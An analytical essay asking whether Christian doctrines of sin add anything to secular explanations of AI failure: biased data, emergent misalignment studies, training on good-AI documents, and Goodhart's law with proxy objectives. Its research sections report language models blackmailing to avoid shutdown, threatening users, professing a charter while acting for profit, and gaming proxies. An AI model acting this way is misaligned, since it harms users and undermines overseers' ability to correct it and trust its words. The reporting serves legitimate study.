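# What sin-based accounts of AI failure add to secular accounts of bias, faulty objectives and bad incentives

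## What Christians mean by sin, and what it would be for the idea to add something

A sin-based account of AI failure attributes the harm an AI system causes to sin in the people who build, sell and use it. Sin here means a moral and spiritual fault that consists in a broken relation to God. Some Christian writers offer such accounts, while secular writers explain the same failures without God. Suppose a lender's software rejects sound applicants because they live in poor districts. An engineer may call this a bug, and a civil rights lawyer may call it an injustice. An economist may point out that the lender paid its staff to cut defaults but not to find the good borrowers it had missed. A preacher may call it the fruit of sin. All four can be right at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the preacher has added anything.

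Most secular explanations of AI failure take one of three forms. The first, "bias in, bias out", is that a system trained on prejudiced or unrepresentative data reproduces those faults. The second, misspecification, is that the objective designers give a system does not match what they or the public want. The third, the incentive account, is that AI systems fail because the people and firms behind them earn rewards for the wrong things. Each explanation suggests its own remedy without relying on theology.

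### Act, disposition and state

Theologians use the word "sin" far more widely than people do in everyday English, where it tends to mean a forbidden pleasure or a small lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) treats sin as an act, a disposition and a state.

A sinful act goes against the will or commands of God. Omissions count, so an engineer who sees a warning and keeps quiet may have sinned. A person can also sin without knowing it. The philosopher Richard Swinburne distinguishes objective sin, which is doing wrong whether or not one realizes it, from subjective sin, which is doing what one believes to be wrong. A team that releases a harmful model in good faith could be guilty of only objective sin.

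A sinful disposition is a standing inclination to act in such ways. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher in the Reformed (Calvinist) tradition, describes it as a disorder of the affections in which people love and hate the wrong things, and love themselves above all. The disposition does not guarantee the act, since nobody commits every wrong that a vice inclines them to.

Sin as a state is a condition a person is in before doing anything. Immanuel Kant believed in sinful acts and dispositions but not in this state. Many theologians also speak of structural sin, meaning sin embedded in laws and institutions.

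Brian Leftow, a philosopher of religion, proposed a definition in 2022 that covers all of these. He considered the older definitions (breaking God's law, disobeying a command, violating a covenant) and found them inadequate. On Leftow's view, sin is at its core the rejection of a proper relation to God, and a person's acts, emotions, desires and settled attitudes can all amount to such a rejection. Parker Haratine, in *Sin*, an article for the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, explains that this requires little awareness. If you want your noisy neighbors gone, and Jones is one of them, you have rejected Jones without knowing it. Similarly, a very selfish person who has never heard of God may be rejecting God, if selfishness is a way of doing so. The definition can therefore apply to engineers and executives who have no religious thoughts.

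That breadth makes it harder to see what the idea of sin adds. Leftow wants any definition to respect certain truisms, including that all morally wrong things are sins. Anyone who finds a wrong behind the lender's software has then also found a sin, with no further evidence needed. Mike Ashfield, in *Five Problems for the Moral Consensus about Sins*, maps the ways in which sins and moral faults might overlap. The majority Christian position appears to be that they coincide exactly, in which case a theologian and a secular moralist could draw up identical lists of who did what wrong. Other theologians hold that every moral fault is a sin but that some sins are not moral faults, which would make the theologian's list longer. The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner, for example, thought that a morally faultless person could still sin by being self-righteous about it.

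Jesse Couenhoven (2009), in *What Sin Is*, observes that many definitions of sin fail to separate it from evils that people merely suffer. Only persons can sin, so a hurricane cannot, however much damage it does. The lender's software cannot either, and any sin in that case belongs to people. Couenhoven's harder case is a trainee doctor whose unthinking mistake harms a patient. The Westminster Larger Catechism, a classic Reformed text, and the modern Catholic catechism both leave it unclear whether that mistake is a sin. Couenhoven defines sin as "culpable evil", an evil for which someone is deeply responsible because it comes from the kind of person they are. By that definition, some programming errors are sins but a great many are not, so a sin-based account has to show that the error it describes is one.

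Most Christian thinkers also hold that sin is a privation, a lack of some good that ought to be there. They reason that God made everything that exists, so if sin were a thing in its own right, God would have made that too. From this, Augustine of Hippo, the most influential Western theologian on the subject, concluded that people who sin want a real good, not something evil in itself, but want it more than a better one. Theologians call this disordered love.

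### Original sin and total depravity

Original sin is the doctrine that all human beings are born into a state that disposes them to do wrong. It is distinctively Christian; Judaism and Islam reject it. Augustine developed it in opposition to Pelagius, who taught that people sin by following Adam's bad example and inherit no fault from him. Church councils at Carthage in 418 and Orange in 529 sided with Augustine.

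Couenhoven divides Augustine's doctrine of original sin into five parts: a first sin, the solidarity of the whole human race with those who committed it, an inherited fault and guilt, a penalty, and a means of passing all this from parents to children. The inherited fault is the relevant part for explaining AI failures. Couenhoven describes it as a condition of disordered desire and ignorance. This is a claim about what people are like, whereas guilt concerns what they deserve, and many contemporary philosophers accept the fault but deny the guilt.

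The churches differ on these points. Catholic teaching describes original sin mainly as the loss of an original holiness and justice, does not hold people personally guilty of it, and calls it "sin" only by analogy. Reformed theologians describe an active corruption of human nature, and many of them add inherited guilt. Orthodox theologians prefer to speak of ancestral sin: people inherit death and a damaged nature that pulls them toward evil, but not guilt for Adam's act. Haratine reports that Orthodox thinkers also hold that a person could in principle live without sinning, though the struggle would never end, whereas the Council of Trent, speaking for Catholics, denied that anyone does. One can therefore draw on all three traditions to argue that every auditor has some pull toward self-serving error, but not on the Orthodox tradition to argue that every auditor will eventually give in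 to it.

Kevin Timpe (2023), in *The Inevitability of Sin*, describes the inevitability of sinful acts as part of the traditional doctrine, and its defenders usually add that no particular sin is inevitable. The philosopher W. Paul Franks objects that this breaks down for someone who makes a single morally significant choice and then dies, because that choice would have to be both inevitably sinful and not inevitably sinful. The contradiction disappears if inevitability is read as high probability over many choices. If a person has an independent 1% chance of choosing wrongly each time, the chance of never doing so is 99% over one choice but about 0.7% (0.99 to the power of 500) over 500. This reading gives up strict inevitability, however, and is closer to Swinburne's milder claim that sin is "almost unavoidable". The 1% rate is invented and the doctrine doesn't supply a real one, so anyone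 who wants to predict how often people will fail has to get the rate from somewhere else.

The Reformed doctrine of total depravity holds that sin affects every human faculty, including reason, though people are not as bad as they could be. John Calvin wrote that we are corrupted "in all parts of our nature". Ruth Groenhout, a philosopher in the same tradition, compares the corruption to a fracture that runs through every part of human reality, rather than a flaw in a few small pockets of it.

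The doctrine is relevant here because it includes reason among the things sin damages. Theologians call this damage the noetic effects of sin, a topic that Plantinga, in *The Nature of Sin*, regrets has fallen out of favor. Plantinga mainly means a failure to know God, and with it a poor grasp of what is worth loving. Another philosopher, Merold Westphal, goes further and proposes a "Law of Inverse Rationality", according to which the more a subject matters to our own existence, the less able we are to think about it undistorted by sinful desire. This comes closer to being testable than most statements about sin, since it implies that people should reason worse about their own standing than about long division.

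### Four ways to add something

Even if the secular accounts are broadly right about the lender's software, as most Christian writers would grant, talk of sin might still add four things.

It might predict something that the rival accounts do not. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable one hypothesis makes an observation than a rival hypothesis does. For an observation E and two accounts A and B,

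likelihood ratio = P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) means the probability of E if A is true. Multiply the odds you gave A against B beforehand by this ratio, and you have the odds you should give afterwards. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way.

Westphal's law can serve as an example, with made-up numbers. Let E be the observation that developers judge their own systems more leniently than they judge other people's. Suppose the sin-based account gives E a probability of 90%. A rival account on which developers go wrong only through lack of information might give it 50%, since ignorance could push their judgments in either direction. The ratio is 1.8, so even odds become 1.8 to 1 in favor of the sin-based account. If the rival is instead ordinary psychology, which has its own account of self-serving judgment and might also give E 90%, the ratio is 1 and E favors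 neither account. Much loose argument about sin and technology is persuasive because it uses the weaker rival.

Theologians usually accept the secular mechanism too, since a lender can have both bad incentives and sinful managers. The fair comparison is therefore between incentives plus sin and incentives alone, and the ratio of the probabilities they give the evidence shows what sin adds. Vagueness also counts against an account. If "people are sinful" fits a developer who hides a fault about as well as one who confesses it, the evidence will favor a rival account that correctly predicted which would happen.

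A second way an account of sin could add something is by changing what people should do. Even if its predictions match those of other accounts, it may bring in different goals or remedies. In the Bible's main metaphors for sin, the description readily suggests the remedy: one washes off a stain, lifts a burden and pays a debt. But suggesting a remedy is a merit only if the diagnosis fits the case. Rachel Sophia Baard, a feminist theologian whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that if all sin is at bottom pride, the cure is humility, and that preaching humility to people who are already oppressed makes their situation worse.

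The idea of sin might also connect problems that otherwise look separate. A theologian may see one disordered love behind prejudiced records, a badly chosen objective and a reckless release date. This connection is useful if finding one problem helps you predict another. Otherwise, it only gives the problems a common name. For example, if a single fault in a firm's leadership causes both its careless data and its rushed releases, finding the careless data should make you expect the rushed releases.

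Or the idea might change only how we judge what happened. Couenhoven takes it as a fixed point of Christian belief that sin makes a person a fit candidate for divine forgiveness and punishment. Calling the lender's conduct sin, unlike calling it a bug, treats it as something people answer for, repent of and are forgiven for. It can do this without changing any prediction about the software.

### McFadyen's test

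In *Bound to Sin*, the theologian Alistair McFadyen (2000) took up a similar question. He asked whether the doctrine of sin can help explain and describe the sexual abuse of children and the Holocaust beyond what secular disciplines already provide. He took the secular accounts seriously and did not expect a friendly reception. In the opening chapter, *The loss of God*, he recalls that the most common response to news of the project was a disbelieving "Why?!"

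He set a demanding standard for theologians. In the chapter *Testing, testing* he describes two temptations. One is to retreat into private morality and spirituality and leave the material world to the secular disciplines. The other is to accept a secular explanation whole and add God as "little more than rhetorical flourish". Either way, God plays no part in explaining the world. This suggests testing any sin-based account of AI by removing God from it and seeing whether anything is missing.

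In *Speaking morally?* McFadyen chooses original sin because modern people find it the most offensive form of the doctrine, and conflict over it should expose assumptions about human beings that usually go unstated. After describing the two cases at length, he needs a point of contact between them and the theology that is central to both but doesn't equate abuse with genocide. In the chapter *Willing* he chooses the will.

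Ordinary moral language treats willing as free choice between options. In *Augustine's will* McFadyen reports that his cases do not fit this picture, because forces larger than any one person can take over a person's will and use it. Augustine's idea of a will in bondage fits better, and McFadyen later writes that this hypothesis "has proved its explanatory power". In *A question of standards* he gives the idea specifically theological content by describing this bondage as idolatry. To worship something is to order one's life around it as the source of meaning and worth, and a bound will is caught up in worshiping the wrong thing. In the next chapter, *Concrete idolatries*, he returns to the two cases to ask whether describing them as idolatry gives a richer understanding. Eden, a Christian bookseller, describes the book's view of sin as centered on joyful worship of the trinitarian God.

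McFadyen's account of the bound will defeats a moral theory built on free choice. Many secular psychologists and sociologists also reject that theory, and their work explains a lot about how abusers groom children and how institutions draw ordinary people into atrocity. Defeating the theory therefore does not show that the idea of sin adds anything to secular psychology. The appeal to idolatry is the step that a secular rival would not take, and McFadyen's standard for it is a richer comprehension of events already known. This standard tests how well the idea describes and unifies those events. It does not test prediction or depend on any fact that could have turned out differently.

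Couenhoven worries instead that McFadyen plays down the link between sin and blame. If sinners are not culpable, it is hard to see how they could deserve punishment, or why anyone should forgive them rather than pity them. The same worry applies to AI. A developer whose will has been captured by the race for market share looks much like the developer in the incentive account, so "sin" must keep some connection to responsibility if it is to be a different explanation.

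The procedure may also be unfair to theology. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams objected to what she called "religion-neutral value theory", the practice of debating God and evil using only values that an opponent of belief would also accept. She argued that the two sides recognise different goods. A secular theory has only goods within the world, while Christianity adds an infinite good who is personal, and finds human happiness in loving intimacy with that good. If sin is above all damage to that relation, a neutral test excludes most of what the doctrine is about from the start. McFadyen makes the related point in *A question of standards* that every description of something as diseased assumes some picture of health, and that secular discussions often assume a thin one, such as normal physical, emotional or social functioning.

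The objection has more force against the parts of the inquiry that concern decisions and judgments than against the count of how often developers hide faults. A believer and an atheist can make that count together, and Adams gives no reason to think they would get different totals. But if an engineer at the lender repents and is reconciled to God while the software goes on rejecting the same applicants, a Christian will think that something of great value has happened, and a neutral scorecard will show no change. Adams is right that the scorecard does not settle who is correct. But a regulator who answers to citizens of every faith and none has to work with something like it, so anyone who hopes to persuade that regulator of a sin-based account will need to show a benefit that it measures.

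## Biased data and inherited fault

"Bias in, bias out" is the secular explanation of AI failure that looks most like original sin, because in both a newcomer inherits a fault from those who came before. Several Christian writers have drawn this parallel, and one of them treats the behavior of early chatbots as a successful test of the doctrine. Part of that claim can be checked against experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers changed a model's training text and measured the effect on its conduct.

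### How a model picks up prejudice

A predictive model finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes two ways prejudice can enter such a model, following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. First, the model may treat prejudiced past decisions as correct answers. A medical school used its old admission files to build a program for sorting applications, and the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had. Second, the model may learn from a skewed sample. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, they will record more arrests there even when people in both break the law equally often.

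In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Sandra Mayson (2019) examines the tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and compares all prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate model of arrests will forecast more arrests for Black people. Removing race and everything that correlates with it makes the forecasts worse. Judges' hunches also draw on the past, but less precisely. Mayson therefore locates the fault in the act of predicting from an unequal past, which is close to what theologians call structural sin. She proposes changing how officials respond to a forecast, for instance by offering support to people at high risk instead of restraining them.

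A hiring example with invented numbers shows why it matters what a model is trained to predict. Fifty men and fifty women apply for jobs with equally good files. In each group, 20 people interview very well and have a 90% chance of doing the job well, 20 interview fairly well (60%) and 10 interview badly (30%). The prejudiced managers hire the 40 men who interview very well or fairly well, but only the 20 women who interview very well. Nobody keeps a record of the interviews. The firm then trains a model on the files and can choose one of three things for it to predict.

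| What the model predicts | Score for a man | Score for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Did the managers hire this person? | 80% | 40% |
| Did this person do the job well? (only those hired) | 75% | 90% |
| Did this person do the job well? (everyone rejected counts as a failure) | 60% | 36% |

The true chance of doing well is 66% for both men and women. If the firm shortlists everyone who scores above 50%, the model that predicts hiring will select all the men and none of the women, which is worse than the managers did on their own. But the model that predicts performance among those hired scores the women higher, because the managers had held women to a higher standard and so hired better ones.

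Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that this "bias reversal" holds for a common class of problems: the more prejudiced the decision-maker was against a group, the more the model favors that group. The result requires that the firm sees outcomes only for people it selected, that the managers knew something missing from the data, and that the outcomes are recorded without prejudice. The last condition probably fails if the same managers write the performance reviews. Still, the result shows that inheritance is not automatic, because whether the model shares the managers' prejudice or reverses it can depend on a technical choice.

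### The theological parallel

*Sons of Disobedience and their Machines* (McKenzie, 2021), written at the evangelical Liberty University, proposes that "human depravity is transmitted via the programming". The argument rests on the Reformed theologian Anthony Hoekema, who held that original sin corrupts reason and will as well as appetite. On this view, a machine that imitates human thought imitates something fallen, and a footnote adds that AI would copy this fallenness "infallibly". McKenzie does not explain how a particular fault gets from a programmer into a program. For much software it plainly doesn't, since a dishonest programmer can still write a sorting routine that works correctly.

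The Cambridge theologian Ximian Xu has a more balanced version in *The Digitalized Image of God and Corrupted Human Nature* (2025). God is the original, human beings are copies, and AI is a copy made by human beings, so it carries over their virtues as well as their vices. Xu follows Augustine in holding that corruption disorders good things without destroying them, since a thing with no good left in it could not be corrupted. One of Xu's examples is Facebook's news feed, where the ranking software and the users' own preferences together deepened political division. Xu's account fits what people see in chatbots, which can be both kind and cruel. But it is hard to disprove, because a machine with any mixture of virtue and vice would fit it.

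Stephen Driscoll, who works for an Australian student ministry, goes further in *AI and the doctrine of sin* (2025), writing that developers "did not program sin into AI; they trained it into AI." Language models need vast amounts of human writing, and nobody has a collection that is consistently holy, truthful or loving. Developers used the internet, which Driscoll thinks fits Paul's list of the works of the flesh in Galatians 5. Driscoll calls the rise of these models a "billion-dollar test of the doctrine of total depravity", and the early chatbots turned out racist, sexist, manipulative and even abusive, as the doctrine would predict.

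### Did the doctrine predict the chatbots?

Driscoll contrasts this result with the predictions of two well-known thinkers, both quoted a week earlier in the magazine Premier Christianity (Driscoll, 2025). The computer scientist Yann LeCun predicted in 2015 that AIs would lack jealousy and other destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that love, hate and pride "would require deliberate expensive effort to recreate in AIs". Microsoft later released Tay, which was posting Nazi material within 16 hours, and its successor Sydney, which threatened users and tried to break up marriages.

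Both forecasts were conditional. Bostrom was writing about a "generic" AI, and a system built to continue human sentences is hardly generic. LeCun could answer that training on the internet is a way of building the emotions in. Driscoll still has a fair point against them, because some chatbots turned out spiteful even though nobody deliberately made them that way.

The hypothesis that models imitate their training text is a stronger secular rival to the sin-based account than the view Driscoll attributes to LeCun and Bostrom. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots showing human vices had a 95% probability under the sin-based account and 5% under that view. Observing those vices would then favor the sin-based account by a likelihood ratio of 19. But anyone who expected models to imitate their training text, and knew that internet text displays those vices, would also have put the probability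 at about 95%. Against that hypothesis the ratio is about 1, so the vices don't favor either explanation.

Secular researchers had described AI systems learning human bias by imitation in three papers published before McKenzie's article, and Driscoll's articles came years later. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports a 2017 result by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. Embeddings built from large public collections of text reproduced the human biases that psychologists measure with the Implicit Association Test. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) remarks that one would "easily hypothesise" that AI agents learning from human language would inherit its biases. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) attributes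 Tay's racist posts to what it learned from its conversations on Twitter.

Driscoll could reply that the imitation hypothesis assumes a vicious internet, while the doctrine of sin explains why the internet is vicious. That is a real difference, but it concerns human beings, and the evidence for it existed before anyone trained a model. A billion-dollar test should reveal more than people could already learn by reading online comments. Driscoll's remark that no consistently good dataset exists suggests a better test. If total depravity touches even the best human writing, a model trained only on that writing should still pick up some vice. The early chatbots cannot settle this, because their developers trained them on nearly everything.

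A secular version of the mirror can also be more specific than the theological one. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) start from simulated tests in which several language models resorted to blackmail. They place blackmail at the far end of a scale that includes the contracts, treaties, ultimatums and forced bargains that fill human writing. Most writing records ordinary cooperation, so models are helpful by default, but they should become coercive when they hold sensitive information, have few ways out and face a threat to their operation. Sornette, Lera and Wu report no experiment of their own, but they predict when vice or virtue will appear, which neither Driscoll nor Xu does. They are nearly as pessimistic as Driscoll about a cure, because they think later training makes coercive patterns less prominent without removing them. Imitation can't explain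 every failure, though, since systems that learn without any human data also go wrong.

### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published surprising evidence about where model vices come from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their experiment. Betley's team fine-tuned a well-behaved language model, which means they gave the finished model a short further round of training on chosen examples, in this case 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they repeated the training with the same code presented as material for a security course, most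 of the effect disappeared.

Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts outside those fields. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The content of the examples matters, not just the extra training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), bad examples produced broad misalignment in every model and field tested, while good examples rarely did.

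One explanation is that text carries information about its author. Someone who calmly gives dangerous advice is probably reckless or malicious in other ways, so training on that advice shifts the model toward that whole character. Nadaf looked for such a character inside a 14-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning it on bad examples. He had the model process identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original model, misaligned answers rose as high as 45.4%.

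A theologian may welcome this. The training examples show only acts, but training on them changes something closer to a disposition, which was available before the model saw those acts. Finding one fault also gives good reason to expect others, as a unifying account of sin ought to. But the same pattern distinguishes careful speakers from reckless ones, so its presence shows that the model can represent a bad character, not that it has one. Nadaf leaves open where the pattern came from, and blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In his own runs, the contrast between insecure code and the security course did not appear in the model's free answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the course. The part of the original finding that looks most like a judgment on intentions may therefore depend on which model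 is trained.

### What happens when the data change

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines the stage before fine-tuning. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, showing AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the bad one. They had written synthetic documents for only some of these scenarios.

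| Text about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would be bad 50% of the time, so the first model was close to chance rather than strongly inclined to choose badly. The drop to 9% is more striking, and it largely survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Adding good examples also did far more than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it, and such examples are missing when the whole subject is filtered out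 of the training data.

Tice and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice tests, and could not afford to repeat the runs. They also found that the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Later repairs can also mislead. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing harmless data into the training hid the misalignment from general tests, but prompts that resembled the bad training still brought it out.

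Anthropic found something similar in its production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In the unfamiliar role of an autonomous agent, they seem to have fallen back on expectations about AI from their earliest training text, and many of those expectations probably came from science fiction. Misconduct was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, reduced the misconduct.

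This evidence separates imitating a text from inheriting its author's sin, which Driscoll treats as the same thing. A novelist who writes about a murderous computer may be issuing a warning. The text that Tice and colleagues filtered out ranged from such fiction to technical papers by safety researchers describing how an AI might deceive people. If that text makes a model worse, the model has picked up what the text depicts, even though the people who wrote it may have been admirable. One would expect this if models imitate their training text, but not if machines inherit the sins of their makers, at least without further assumptions.

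The ease of the repair also weakens the parallel with original sin. Language models resemble the sinners Pelagius described more than Augustine's, because they pick up vice from examples and better examples remove much of it. A chatbot's vice is therefore a poor model of inherited human fault, and developers can infer little from its origin in human writing about whether they can remove it. None of this refutes original sin, which is a doctrine about human beings, and a Christian can say that human sin explains why so many of the examples were bad.

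### Can sinful people write good rules?

Driscoll thinks they cannot get rid of it, and has an argument that does not depend on the internet. Some developers train models on a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Driscoll predicts that this too "will falter, because those rules too originate from sinful minds." Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Everyone who writes principles for a model is sinful.
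2. Their sin distorts the principles they write.
3. Training passes the distortion on to the model.
4. A model with that distortion will fail to behave well.

Christians will grant that the people who wrote the principles are sinful, and secular readers can accept a version of this, that nobody is free of self-interest and prejudice. The claim that this distorts the principles is more doubtful. Even total depravity does not mean that sin spoils every sentence, and "do not blackmail people" is no less sound because a sinner wrote it. If the principles are distorted, Merold Westphal's law (that people think less clearly the more a subject touches their own existence) suggests that the distortion is most likely in the clauses about the company's own authority and profits.

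Training also doesn't reliably pass on what the writers put in. The hiring example showed that it can fail to pass on prejudice, and it can fail to pass on the good parts too. Finally, "fail to behave well" needs a standard of comparison. A model that blackmails people in one test out of five has certainly behaved badly, but it may be much better than the model before it.

The weak version of this conclusion is that some fault passes from the writers to the model. This is easy to believe and hard to refute, since no model is faultless and almost any result would fit. The strong version is that a model cannot be better than its source. Only the strong version would give developers a reason to expect little from written principles, and it conflicts with the results.

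Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs that live up to it, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another set of tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time before further training. Training on thousands of examples of not misbehaving reduced this only to 15%, but when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Sonnet 4 drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Training on the rewritten versions reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. So a model that misbehaved in more than a fifth of its tests, guided by a document that fallible people wrote, produced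 the training examples for a much better model. This is compatible with Xu's reading of Augustine, because if corruption leaves real good in place, revision can select it.

Driscoll can reply that good conduct in a test may not be virtue. He writes that rewarding a model for pleasing its raters teaches it to simulate virtue when convenient, and may produce a Pharisee, correct on the outside and false within. Some evidence supports him. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers also concede that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

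An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes even closer to his Pharisee. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships fairly, then on 8,192 practice decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that favored profit. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time, but still endorsed it as warmly in conversation. In a related experiment using trial-and-error training, a model often worked through the charter's rules, sometimes word for word, and took the profitable option anyway.

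The written principles faltered, as Driscoll said they would, but the experiment also tested the reverse case. A model trained first on documents about maximizing profit chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after later training in which 2% of the practice decisions favored the charter. The profit principle held up somewhat better than the charter, perhaps because "pick the cheapest" is easier to learn than seven clauses. In both cases, the cause was a small amount of later training that pulled in the opposite direction, not who wrote the documents.

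To test Driscoll's own explanation, researchers would have to keep the training the same and vary who writes the charter. If every writer is a sinner, they would have no charter by a sinless writer for comparison, but they could compare charters by writers who had more to gain from what the charter allowed with charters by writers who had less.

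## Faulty objectives and disordered love

A system trained on no human text can still go wrong, because someone has to give it a goal. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and video sites use minutes watched as a proxy for viewers' satisfaction. The result is often misspecification, a mismatch between the objective the system is given and what its designers want. Researchers have proved theorems about when this does harm, and the theorems hold whatever the designers' motives. A Christian writer can accept all of them and still ask why people choose and keep the proxies they do.

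### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. People now usually state Goodhart's law in a simpler form, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern: a measure of success that becomes the target stops being a good measure. The same paper gives the example of a campaign against rats in French colonial Hanoi that paid a bounty for each rat tail. Rat catchers responded by cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed.

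*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. The simplest, called regressional, occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. Suppose a test score is ability plus luck, and both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 then has, on average, an ability of 2 and luck of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. It need not do much harm, since a recruiter who knows about it can discount high scores, and the top scorer still has the highest expected ability.

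Extremal failures occur when people push a measure into conditions where it no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking the damage when the damage is worst. Causal failures occur when acting on the measure changes what connected it to the goal. If a company uses a map of wind speeds to pack windmills into one area, the windmills slow the wind that the map measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version of this for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that learns to score answers may reward length, and a model trained to score well will write longer answers that are no better.

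The Hanoi bounty is an example of the fourth kind, adversarial failure, in which someone with other goals exploits the measure. The rat catchers were dishonest, but the windmill example doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Manheim and Garrabrant say regulators rely on proxies because their knowledge is incomplete.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure can make things worse.

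### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose a town splits a budget of 10 between clinics (a) and schools (b). Both have diminishing returns, and the true value of a split is √a + √b. The town's planning software measures only the clinics' value, so its proxy is √a.

| Clinics / schools | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0.00 | 3.16 |
| 2 / 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
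| 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the top half of the table, the proxy works well because raising it also raises the true value. Shifting a small amount of money from b to a adds value at a rate of 1/(2√a) and removes it at a rate of 1/(2√b). The two rates are equal at 5/5, and after that every shift loses more than it gains. Moving from 5/5 to 10/0 raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. The largest loss comes from the last unit, from 9/1 to 10/0, which adds 0.16 to the proxy and takes 0.84 off the true value.

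Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, as the schools did. This happens because, while any school money remains, the robot can raise its score by moving it to something its objective includes.

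Their main theorem is that a robot that keeps optimizing a fixed proxy will push the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The town's loss stops at 3.16 because school spending can't go below zero, but where a neglected good can keep getting worse, the total can too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy consisted of revenue and engagement, total value rose for a while, leveled off and then dropped quickly. Every other pair of features also left people worse off than when they started.

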